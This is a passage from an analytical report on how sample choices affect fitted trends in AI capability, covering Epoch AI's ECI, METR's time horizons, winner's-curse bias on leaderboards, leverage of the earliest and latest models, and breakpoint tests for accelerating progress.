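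An analyst who wants the pace of typical models should therefore check whether coverage stayed constant and define "typical". A median across releases gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with millions of users, and it gives more weight to developers that release often. Alibaba made 8 of the 41 models listed for early 2026, compared with 2 of the 33 for early 2025. Without Alibaba's models, the 2026 median would be 151.0 instead of 149.4 (own calculation).

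### Why record scores tend to be lucky

Fitting only record-holders avoids most of these problems with coverage, but it introduces a bias of its own. Every measured score is the sum of the model's true ability and some error:

measured score = ability + error

The error in a model's score is as likely to be positive as negative if the model is chosen in advance, but more likely to be positive if the model is chosen for having the highest score, because a positive error helps a model rank first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

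Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the effect in the simplest case, where N contenders have the same ability and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner's score then exceeds its ability by σ · m_N on average, where m_N is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. m_N is 0.56 for 2 contenders and 1.54 for 10. An error that raises every model's score equally cannot change which model wins, so only the differences between the models' errors matter here.

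Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias on 14 public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the result to the benchmark's full size. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, had 173 entries, two of which tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute about 0.9 percentage points of that score to luck. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

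The bias depends heavily on the number of tasks, and halving it takes roughly four times as many. Across the 14 leaderboards, the bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest value came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by splitting each benchmark in two, picking the top-scoring model on one half and scoring it again on the other. Across benchmarks, that model's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for other causes of inflated scores, such as models having seen the tasks during training.

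Successive ECI records are often close too. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the overall record rose 17 times, and 9 of these increases were smaller than 2 points. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points (own calculations). The order of two such models may be more certain than the standard error suggests, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together and some errors probably affect both models in the same way.

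Luck can even create a trend where there is none. If 100 equally able models came out one after another, each with an independent error of 2 points, the highest score so far would rise to about 5 points above their true ability, while the median score would stay close to it. Xu and colleagues point out that ranking inflates scores near the top of a leaderboard and deflates those near the bottom, so models in the middle are affected least.

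### How more competition tilts the line

Luck that adds the same number of points to every record leaves the slope unchanged. But this bias can grow over time if more models compete for the top spot. The table shows the top model's average error when each competing model's error has a standard deviation of 2 points (own calculation).

| Equally able contenders | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|
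| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

If the number of contenders in each period rises from 2 to 10 over three years, the average error of the best model rises from 1.1 to 3.1 points. This adds about 0.65 points a year to the slope, roughly 5% of the 12.1 points a year by which the best ECI score rose. Each additional contender adds less, and going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.7 points in total. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a paper about improving the software around a model, proves that the bias is at most σ · √(2 ln N) for errors with thin tails, such as normal ones. This limit also grows more slowly as N rises, and it holds even if the contenders differ in ability.

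The example assumes that all contenders are equally able and have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. Equal ability is the least realistic of these assumptions. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that differences in true ability can only reduce the bias, because a truly better model needs less luck to win. If ability is also normally distributed, Arbuzov's formula multiplies the bias by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. If ability varies as much as the errors, λ is one half and the tilt falls from 0.65 to 0.46 points a year. Errors that the contenders share would reduce it further, while frequent extreme errors could increase it.

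Measurement errors are also smaller for recent models. GPT-4's wider interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. With these values, a rise from 2 contenders to 10 would add 0.47 points a year even if all the models were equally able (own calculation). Better measurement of recent models therefore offsets part of the effect of having more contenders.

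It is also doubtful that the number of real contenders grew fivefold. In the first half of 2023, two models in Epoch AI's table were within 5 points of the best score, including the best model itself, and both were versions of GPT-4. The first-half count was seven in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in 2026. If this count is fair, almost all of the increase came in the first year. A rise from 2 contenders to 5 over three years would add 0.4 points a year (own calculation).

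Other evidence suggests that the competition has become tighter. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Arena ratings of the four leading companies' best models were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, compared with about 97 in the previous year's report. By the standard Elo formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes and a 97-point lead about 64% (own calculation). This makes the assumption of equal ability more realistic, at least on Arena.

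Some models competing for the top score are never published, so an analyst who counts only published models would underestimate the number of contenders. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few favored companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models several times. Private testing would raise the whole fitted line if developers tested about as many versions every year, and would also make it steeper if the practice spread.

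On these figures, luck changes the slope of the ECI frontier by a few percent. Uneven coverage of small models changed the growth of the median by about a quarter.

### How the timing of releases affects the fit

An ordinary fit gives every model equal weight, so a period with many releases affects the fitted slope more than a period with few. This makes no difference if progress is steady. Suppose instead that capability rises by 5 points in one year and 15 in the next. With 10 evenly spaced releases in each year, the fitted slope is 10 points a year. With 4 releases in the slow year and 16 in the fast one, it is 11.0, and with 16 in the slow year and 4 in the fast one, it is 9.0 (own calculation), although capability improved equally fast in all three cases.

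A series of records has a related problem, because a period without a new record adds no data points. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. That is 30% of the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4 is only one of the 18 records. Several later records were set by minor upgrades released only weeks or months after the model they beat.

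One remedy is a daily series of the best score available on each day. Epoch AI used two versions in its study of whether progress had accelerated. The first repeats the latest record each day until a new model beats it, so GPT-4's score appears 352 times. The second draws a straight line from each record to the next, as if capability had risen steadily between them. The results below use both versions for the ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, with reasoning and non-reasoning models combined (own calculations).

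| Series | Data points | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| One point per record | 18 | 13.6 points a year |
| Daily, record carried forward | 1,184 | 12.4 |
| Daily, straight line between records | 1,184 | 12.7 |

The slope is lower in both daily series because they weight the slow first year by its full length. A period without new records can also raise the slope, depending on when it occurs. Claude Fable 5 set the last record, 84 days before Epoch AI's data end on 1 September 2026. Carrying its score forward through those 84 days raises the slope of the first daily series from 12.4 to 12.7, because the score is still above the fitted line.

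The two daily series also measure slightly different things. The carried-forward series shows what people could use on a given day, but more frequent releases can make its progress look faster, as Epoch AI mentions. Suppose the underlying technology improves by 12 points a year and every new model matches it on the day of release. If models come out once a year, the best available model is on average 6 points behind the technology, but if they come out monthly, it is only half a point behind. A gradual switch from yearly to monthly releases over three years would therefore add about 1.8 points a year to the slope (own calculation). The series with straight lines largely removes this effect, so it is better for measuring the pace of the technology.

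Neither version adds evidence, since all 1,184 daily values come from the same 18 scores. The standard formula for a margin of error treats each point as an independent measurement, so using 1,184 points instead of 18 would make the margin roughly eight times narrower without any new test results. Checking the fit by leaving out one day at a time would be equally misleading, because the days on either side have nearly the same score. Epoch AI instead left out continuous blocks covering 10% of the days, which can remove the entire period for which a record stood.

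Even the 18 records are not fully independent, because a lucky score raises the bar for every later model.

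## How much do the first and last models in the sample matter?

An error in a model's score shifts the fitted slope more the further the model is from the average date, so the oldest and newest models matter most. Rearranging the slope formula gives the exact weight of each score:

b = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ, where wᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ (tⱼ − t̄)²

The weight wᵢ is negative for models released before the average release date, positive for models released after it, and close to zero for models released near it. The example below has five models released a year apart, whose true scores rise by exactly 10 points a year (own calculation).

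| Year | True score | Slope if this score alone is 5 points too high | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 110 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 120 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 130 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 140 | 11.0 | 0.6 |

Statisticians measure this pull as leverage. For a sample of n models, the leverage of model i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)² / Σ (tⱼ − t̄)²

If a model's score rises by one point, the fitted line at that model's date rises by hᵢ points, where hᵢ is the model's leverage. Leverage depends only on the models' dates, so an analyst can calculate it before seeing any scores.

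Removing a model with high leverage doesn't change the slope if the model lies on the line fitted to the other models. In general, removing model i changes the slope by −wᵢ · eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the model's vertical distance from the line fitted to all the models. The slope therefore changes a lot only if the model is far from both the average date and the line.

### METR's three start dates

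The table compares the three doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* with those in the version it replaced. Doubling times are in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Older version, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

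In the new version, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 makes the fitted growth 2.2 times as fast. Replacing the old tasks with the new ones, with the start fixed at 2024, makes it 1.2 times as fast (own calculations). Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters even less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each case.

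METR calculated the intervals in the table by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs. They show how much the result could change with other tasks or runs, but not with other models or a different start date.

The two versions also use different models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the older version, and the number of record-holders fell from 17 to 11. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others had trailed the frontier so far at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so METR kept their old estimates and combined them with the new ones. The 196.5-day figure therefore comes from a series that mixes two task collections.

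METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs, and only a small part to its new testing software. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of its November 2023 successor by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Changes in opposite directions at the two ends of a sample affect the slope of the fitted line more than changes of the same size in the middle.

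These revisions also changed the apparent size of the speed-up. Growth since 2023 was 18% faster than growth since 2019 in the older version and 50% faster in Time Horizon 1.1 (own calculations), although the newest model in both was Claude Opus 4.5.

### How GPT-2 anchors the long trend

The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 35 days but left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged. Leverage explains most of this difference. The calculation below uses GPT-2, for which Kwa and colleagues reported a horizon of 2 seconds, and six record-holders from METR's new estimates, with horizons in minutes: the original GPT-4 (3.5), its November 2023 successor (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). The calculation dates each model by its developer's announcement.

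| Change to the data | Doubling time with GPT-2 | Doubling time without GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 187 days | 137 days |
| GPT-2's horizon is twice as long | 202 | not applicable |
| The original GPT-4's horizon is twice as long | 189 | 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long | 182 | 128 |

Fits to these few models give doubling times close to METR's own results of 196.5 and 130.8 days. GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.86 because it came out four years before any other model in this sample. With GPT-2 included, the original GPT-4's release date is fairly near the average, so GPT-4 has little effect on the fit. Without GPT-2, GPT-4 becomes the oldest model, and the same error in its horizon shifts the doubling time by about 17 days instead of 2.

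With the older version's horizons for the same models, the doubling time would be about 195 days with GPT-2 and 172 days without it. METR's revision therefore shortens the doubling time by 8 days in the long series and 35 days in the short one. The two versions of GPT-4, both from 2023, account for almost three quarters of the change in the short series (own calculations). Forecasts based on the trend since 2023 therefore depend heavily on how well METR measured these two models.

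GPT-4's time horizon falls in a range that is hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

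Nguyen and Fithian's method substantially changed the estimated horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. This makes any doubling time that starts with GPT-4 less reliable, but it does not show that METR's trend is false. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the result almost matched METR's original chart after rescaling, so METR's line may track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

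GPT-2's horizon has a different weakness. To measure models from before 2023, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. They noticed a jump in success rates between these tasks and the longer ones, which come from other collections. The long trend therefore depends on comparing GPT-2's ability to answer very short questions with later models' ability to complete software projects. But GPT-2 is so much older than the other models that even a large error in its horizon has a limited effect on the trend. Doubling its horizon lengthens the doubling time by 8%.

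### A more stable start on the ECI

The trend for Epoch AI's 13 record-holding reasoning models depends much less on where it starts. The slopes below are my own calculations from Epoch AI's table, with the ordinary 95% margin of error for a straight-line fit.

| Sample | Models | Points per year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All record-holders from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 14.2 | ± 1.4 |
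| Without o1-mini | 12 | 13.9 | ± 1.7 |
| Starting with o3 | 10 | 14.6 | ± 2.4 |
| Starting with GPT-5 | 8 | 16.7 | ± 3.2 |
| Without Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 14.0 | ± 1.6 |

The fit starting with GPT-5 is steeper, which could mean that progress sped up in the second half of 2025. But its margin runs from 13.5 to 19.9 and includes the slope for all 13 models. The true margins are probably wider, since successive records are not fully independent.

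The first model matters far more if the sample goes back to GPT-4 and combines reasoning and non-reasoning models. The 18 records in that series give a growth rate of 13.6 points a year, or 15.8 without GPT-4 (own calculation). GPT-4 has nearly the same leverage in this sample as o1-mini has among the reasoning models (about 0.36), but GPT-4 is 9.3 points above its fitted line, while o1-mini is only 0.7 points below its own. GPT-4 therefore raises the start of the line and flattens the slope.

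The reasoning trend therefore looks stable partly because Epoch AI chose to start a new line with o1-mini. That choice is well justified, since reasoning models really changed how AI systems work. But starting a new line matters more than whether o1-mini is included, so an analyst who reports only that dropping o1-mini changes little would leave out the more important choice.

### When the newest models are too capable to measure

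METR's tasks are too short for the newest models in its series. It warns about measurements above 16 hours because so few tasks are that long. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach this range. METR had noted in March 2026 that no task was longer than 30 hours.

Even below 16 hours there is little evidence. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. The 2026 critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that short tasks provide almost no information about a strong model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of attempts on the 82 tasks shorter than 4 minutes, so only the much rarer long tasks can show where its success rate falls to half. A METR researcher replied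 that the model's true horizon was too long for the task collection to measure accurately.

The result also depends on the curve METR fits to the success rates. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. One reason is that a few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point toward longer tasks.

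This uncertainty affects the growth rate more when the sample is short. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. In the earlier example with four models from 2025, moving only that model's horizon from the bottom to the top of its interval shortens the doubling time from 192 to 81 days. In the seven-model series that starts with GPT-2, the same change shortens it only from 192 to 181 days (own calculations). The range for the short sample is too wide because the models share part of this error, and shared errors partly cancel out. They don't cancel out completely because errors at the ceiling mainly affect the newest models.

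Leaving out every horizon above 16 hours would create a bias instead. Suppose that two models come out every four months, one with twice the typical horizon and one with half, and that the typical horizon grows from 1 hour to 8 hours over a year. The last two models have horizons of 16 and 4 hours. If an analyst drops the 16-hour model as unreliable but keeps the 4-hour one, the fitted doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 5.2 (own calculation). Ending the sample before the first unreliable measurement avoids this bias but loses the most recent evidence.

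METR has since tried to raise the limit on what its tasks can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports measurements on a new collection of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the collection includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks should make the newest models easier to measure, but they also mean that the end of the series depends on different tasks from the middle, as the start already does.

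A benchmark with a higher ceiling gives some idea of how much the newest models matter when they can be measured. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. It compared the computing time a model needed to reach a given result with the time the best human expert needed. By this measure, the efficiency of frontier models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

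Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the fit many times on resampled data. The median doubling time was 2.7 months with all the models and 3.0 months without the two newest. Removing one more model leaves the eight from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, and gives a doubling time of 3.7 months (own calculation from their published scores and Epoch AI's release dates). The newest models therefore make recent growth look faster, but it is still rapid without them.

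The start date adds to the uncertainty in the same study. Fixing GPT-5.2 as the first model of the recent period narrows the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months. Jaffe and Sherburn's wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because they inferred from the same data when the faster growth began.

### Recent models or the whole series?

The main argument for a sample of only recent models is that old models may be a poor guide to current progress. GPT-2 was a text generator that could not use tools, while recent models can work on software projects for hours. If developers have found faster ways to improve their models, a line fitted to both periods understates the current pace. Kwa and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2025, when o3 was further above their long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

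A longer sample period makes the fitted growth rate more precise, and the gain is larger than the extra models alone would give. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the period halves both the number of models and their typical distance from the average release date. The sum of squared distances in the slope formula falls to an eighth, so the standard error of the slope grows about 2.8-fold. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven frontier models.

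Estimates from a single year of models can be unstable. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days from models released in 2024. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 185 days for the same year and task collection, and at 135 days for 2025. The two analyses may have included different models, which can easily change the result when a year has only a handful.

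A long sample also leaves less room to pick a start date that gives the desired answer, if the analyst uses all the available data. But whoever compiles the data still chooses where they begin. Kwa and colleagues could start in 2019 only because they wrote new tasks for older models, and Epoch AI's table has no models from before 2023.

One test of the two approaches is how well they would have predicted later models. On METR's older tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, this would have grown to 198 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. At the rate from 2024 models, it would have grown to 276 minutes (own calculations). METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks was 289 minutes, which is closer to the second prediction, but the 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes includes both.

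The ECI allows a sharper test. Suppose an analyst had fitted a line to past ECI records in October 2025, just after GPT-5 Pro came out, and used it to predict the next six records, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. The table compares the results for three samples (own calculations from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores).

| Sample ending with GPT-5 Pro | Records | Slope, points per year | Average error of the six predictions |
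|---|---|---|---|
| Since GPT-4 | 12 | 12.4 | 3.0 points |
| Since o1-mini | 7 | 12.7 | 1.5 |
| Since o3 | 4 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

The lines fitted to all three samples predicted too little progress for Claude Fable 5, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. The shortest sample gave the worst prediction because it had only four records and progress happened to be slow between o3 and GPT-5 Pro, so its line extended that slow pace into the future. The longest sample gave almost the same slope as the one starting with o1-mini, but its line was too low by late 2025 because it was also fitted to the slow first year after GPT-4.

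This is a single test on one index, and the scores include revisions that were not available in October 2025. Still, it is some evidence against simply using the most recent models. The sample that did best began with a known change in how developers built their models, and an analyst could have chosen that starting point without looking at the slope.

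## Does the evidence that progress has accelerated survive a different sample?

Epoch AI has published three analyses of whether AI progress has sped up, and each found that it has on at least some measures. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models represent the period before it.

### One bend in a line of records

For the first analysis, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and took the 17 models that had set a new record by the end of 2025. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

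score = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. Of the 5,000 dates tried for τ, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year until that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra numbers:

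AIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + 2k

In this formula, n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable values. A lower AIC is better, and the bent line had an AIC of 43.6, compared with 48.8 for the straight line. The bent line also had the lower BIC, a related criterion that penalizes adjustable values more heavily. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

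The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

The rate of 8.3 points a year also combines a fast period with a slow one. From Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the best score rose by 13.4 points a year. From GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, it rose by 1.4 points a year (own calculations from Epoch AI's scores). Progress after the breakpoint was therefore much faster than in the year before it, but perhaps hardly faster than in 2022. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, which come from few benchmarks. The 90% interval for one early record-holder, Megatron-Turing NLG, runs from 94 to 127 points.

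### The earlier rate depends on who counts

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI left out everything before 2023 and split the models by type instead of using a breakpoint. This gave the slopes of 14 points a year for record-holding reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones.

The slower line continues until February 2025, by which time reasoning models had already overtaken non-reasoning ones, so it does not describe the frontier before the change. To measure the frontier's earlier pace, an analyst should use only the models that beat every earlier model of either kind. Five models did so before the first reasoning models appeared, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The table compares the possible earlier rates. Except in the last row, they were calculated for this report from Epoch AI's September scores.

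| Models that represent the earlier period | Number | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall records, March 2023 to June 2024 | 5 | 2.3 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | 10 | 6.4 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Overall records, December 2021 to April 2024 (first analysis) | 6 | 8.3 |

The reasoning models improved by 14.2 points a year, which is six times the rate in the first row and 2.2 times the rate in the third. Without GPT-4, the speed-up is only 1.2-fold or 1.3-fold.

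GPT-4 has this much influence because it came out almost a year before the next record. The rows without GPT-4 show that the evidence for a slow start depends on one score. They are not better estimates of the earlier pace, because removing GPT-4 also removes the slow year that followed it from the sample.

Epoch AI's score of 126.2 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 may be too high, since the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the March version was no better than the June one, the earlier rate would be 5.9 points a year instead of 2.3 (own calculation), which is still less than half the later rate. METR's original time horizons also suggest slow progress in this period. They were 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4, 8.6 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 6.6 for the April 2024 version.

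Where Epoch AI draws the line between reasoning and non-reasoning models matters less. For simplicity, it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. That includes Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, even though it does not reason at length before answering. Adding Kimi K2's score of 140.6 to the non-reasoning records raises their slope only from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year (own calculation).

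### The best model, the top five and the typical model

The speed-up looks different again if the sample includes more than the record-holders. The table shows the yearly gain, in points, in three summaries of Epoch AI's September scores. The first two columns use all models released by the end of June each year, and the last uses only those released in the first half of that year (own calculations).

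| Year to mid- | Best score | Average of the five best | Median new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| 2025 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| 2026 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 9.7 |

The average of the five best models also rose faster after mid-2024, but only about 1.5 times as fast as before. In the year to mid-2024, the record hardly moved, but the average rose because other developers were catching up with GPT-4. The table has no models from before 2023, so its top-five average for mid-2023 may be too low. If so, the true gain in the year to mid-2024 was smaller and the speed-up larger.

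The median shows no acceleration. Much of its early growth comes from small models dropping out of Epoch AI's list, so the median is poor evidence that progress in typical models slowed. But it does mean the finding of faster progress applies to the best models and should not be extended to AI models in general.

### A jump or a faster slope?

A one-time jump in scores can look like faster growth even if the pace is the same before and after it. Suppose that scores rise by 6 points a year, jump by 5 points when developers discover a new method, and then continue rising by 6 points a year. If releases are evenly spaced, a line fitted to the two years centered on the jump has a slope of 9.75 points a year. In general, a jump of J points in the middle of a sample that covers T years adds about 1.5 · J / T to the slope (own calculation). The extra slope disappears once the sample no longer includes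 the jump, so a forecaster who extends the fitted line will predict too much progress.

The ECI probably contains such a jump. When o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024, Epoch AI's reasoning line was already at 137.3 points and its non-reasoning line at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Epoch AI's first analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not detect a jump. The table compares three other fits to the 18 overall records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, with and without GPT-4. In the second and third rows, the change happens at o1-mini (own calculations).

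| Description | Points per year | Squared error | Points per year without GPT-4 | Squared error without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 13.6 | 167 | 15.8 | 31 |
| One slope and a jump | 11.4, jump of 5.4 | 133 | 14.1, jump of 3.7 | 15 |
| Two separate lines | 2.3, then 14.2 | 19 | 11.5, then 14.2 | 15 |

The evidence that the slope changed in this series, and not only the level, comes almost entirely from GPT-4 and the long gap before its successor. With GPT-4 in the sample, a jump fits poorly unless the slope also changes, but once GPT-4 is removed, a jump of 3.7 points with no change in slope fits almost exactly as well as two different slopes.

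The first row also shows why the single line has a slope of 13.6 points a year, close to that of the reasoning models alone. Two thirds of the weight in that fit is on the difference between the average early model and the average later model, which includes the jump. An analyst could therefore fit a line to a sample that includes a year of almost no progress and get a rate that seems to confirm the recent trend.

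The faster slope after the jump is better supported. The trend for reasoning models hardly changes if it starts with o3, seven months after o1-mini, so the jump does not cause the faster slope.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader test using the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

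Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways. One sample contained only models that were state of the art on release. Another contained the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two were the daily series with and without straight lines between records. It then fitted eight curves to each sample:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
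- a line that could bend once
- a line with a small logarithmic acceleration
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Altogether this gives 128 combinations of measure, sample and curve.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of the data, compared its predictions with what came next, then added one more data point and repeated. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Testing predictions is stricter than comparing fits to the whole sample, because a flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly.

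The main conclusions held for all four samples. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onward. Two separate lines usually fit best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep.

This is the best evidence that the finding does not depend on one frontier rule. But all four samples consist mostly of leading models, so the test provides little evidence about typical ones. The three measures are also not independent, because they score many of the same models and some of the mathematics benchmarks are also used to calculate the ECI. The best-performing curve benefits from hindsight too, because an analyst in June 2024, when the ECI tests began, could not have known to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

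A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

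Epoch AI could not determine what form the acceleration took. On any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves did about as well as the separate lines. If growth is speeding up continuously, there is no single later rate to estimate.

### When did the change happen?

The estimated date varies by almost two years, depending on the measure and the sample.

| Measure | Method | Estimated date |
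|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2026 scores | Two joined lines (own calculation) | February 2024 |
| ECI, first analysis | Two joined lines (Epoch AI) | 8 April 2024 |
| ECI, first analysis with one record replaced | Two joined lines (own calculation) | 13 May 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Two joined lines (Epoch AI) | October 2024 |
| Efficiency in AI research | Two separate lines (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 11 December 2025 |

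The replaced record is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the first analysis listed with 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024. In the September table, the May version has only 127.2 points, while a version from September 2024 has 132.7. The first analysis therefore probably combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. With the lower score, Gemini 1.5 Pro would not have set a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set one in June instead. This correction delays the breakpoint by five weeks and changes the two rates only slightly, to 8.2 and 16.3 points a year.

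The February date comes from fitting the 18 records in the September table with a line that cannot fall before the breakpoint. In this fit, the best score rises by less than one point a year before February 2024 and by 15.8 points a year afterwards. No model set a record between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the data contain little information about when in that interval the pace changed.

A breakpoint in early 2024 does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, even though the first ones appeared that September. The fitted lines have to meet at the breakpoint, so they cannot show a sudden jump. To get close to the much higher scores of the first reasoning models, the fitted line has to start rising before the scores did, so the method tends to date such a change too early. Epoch AI also points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and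 error on tasks with a score), let models spend more computation on each answer, and trained them to reason step by step. These changes came too close together for their dates to show which one caused any acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a breakpoint differently in their study of how efficiently models choose experiments. They tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, fitted a separate line to each side, and kept the date with the largest value of Chow's F-statistic:

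F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the total squared error of a single line, and RSS₂ is that of the two separate lines. A large F means the split improves the fit by more than two extra parameters would be expected to by chance. An analyst who tries many break dates and keeps the one that fits best will often find a fairly large F by chance, so the usual significance thresholds are too lenient for such a search.

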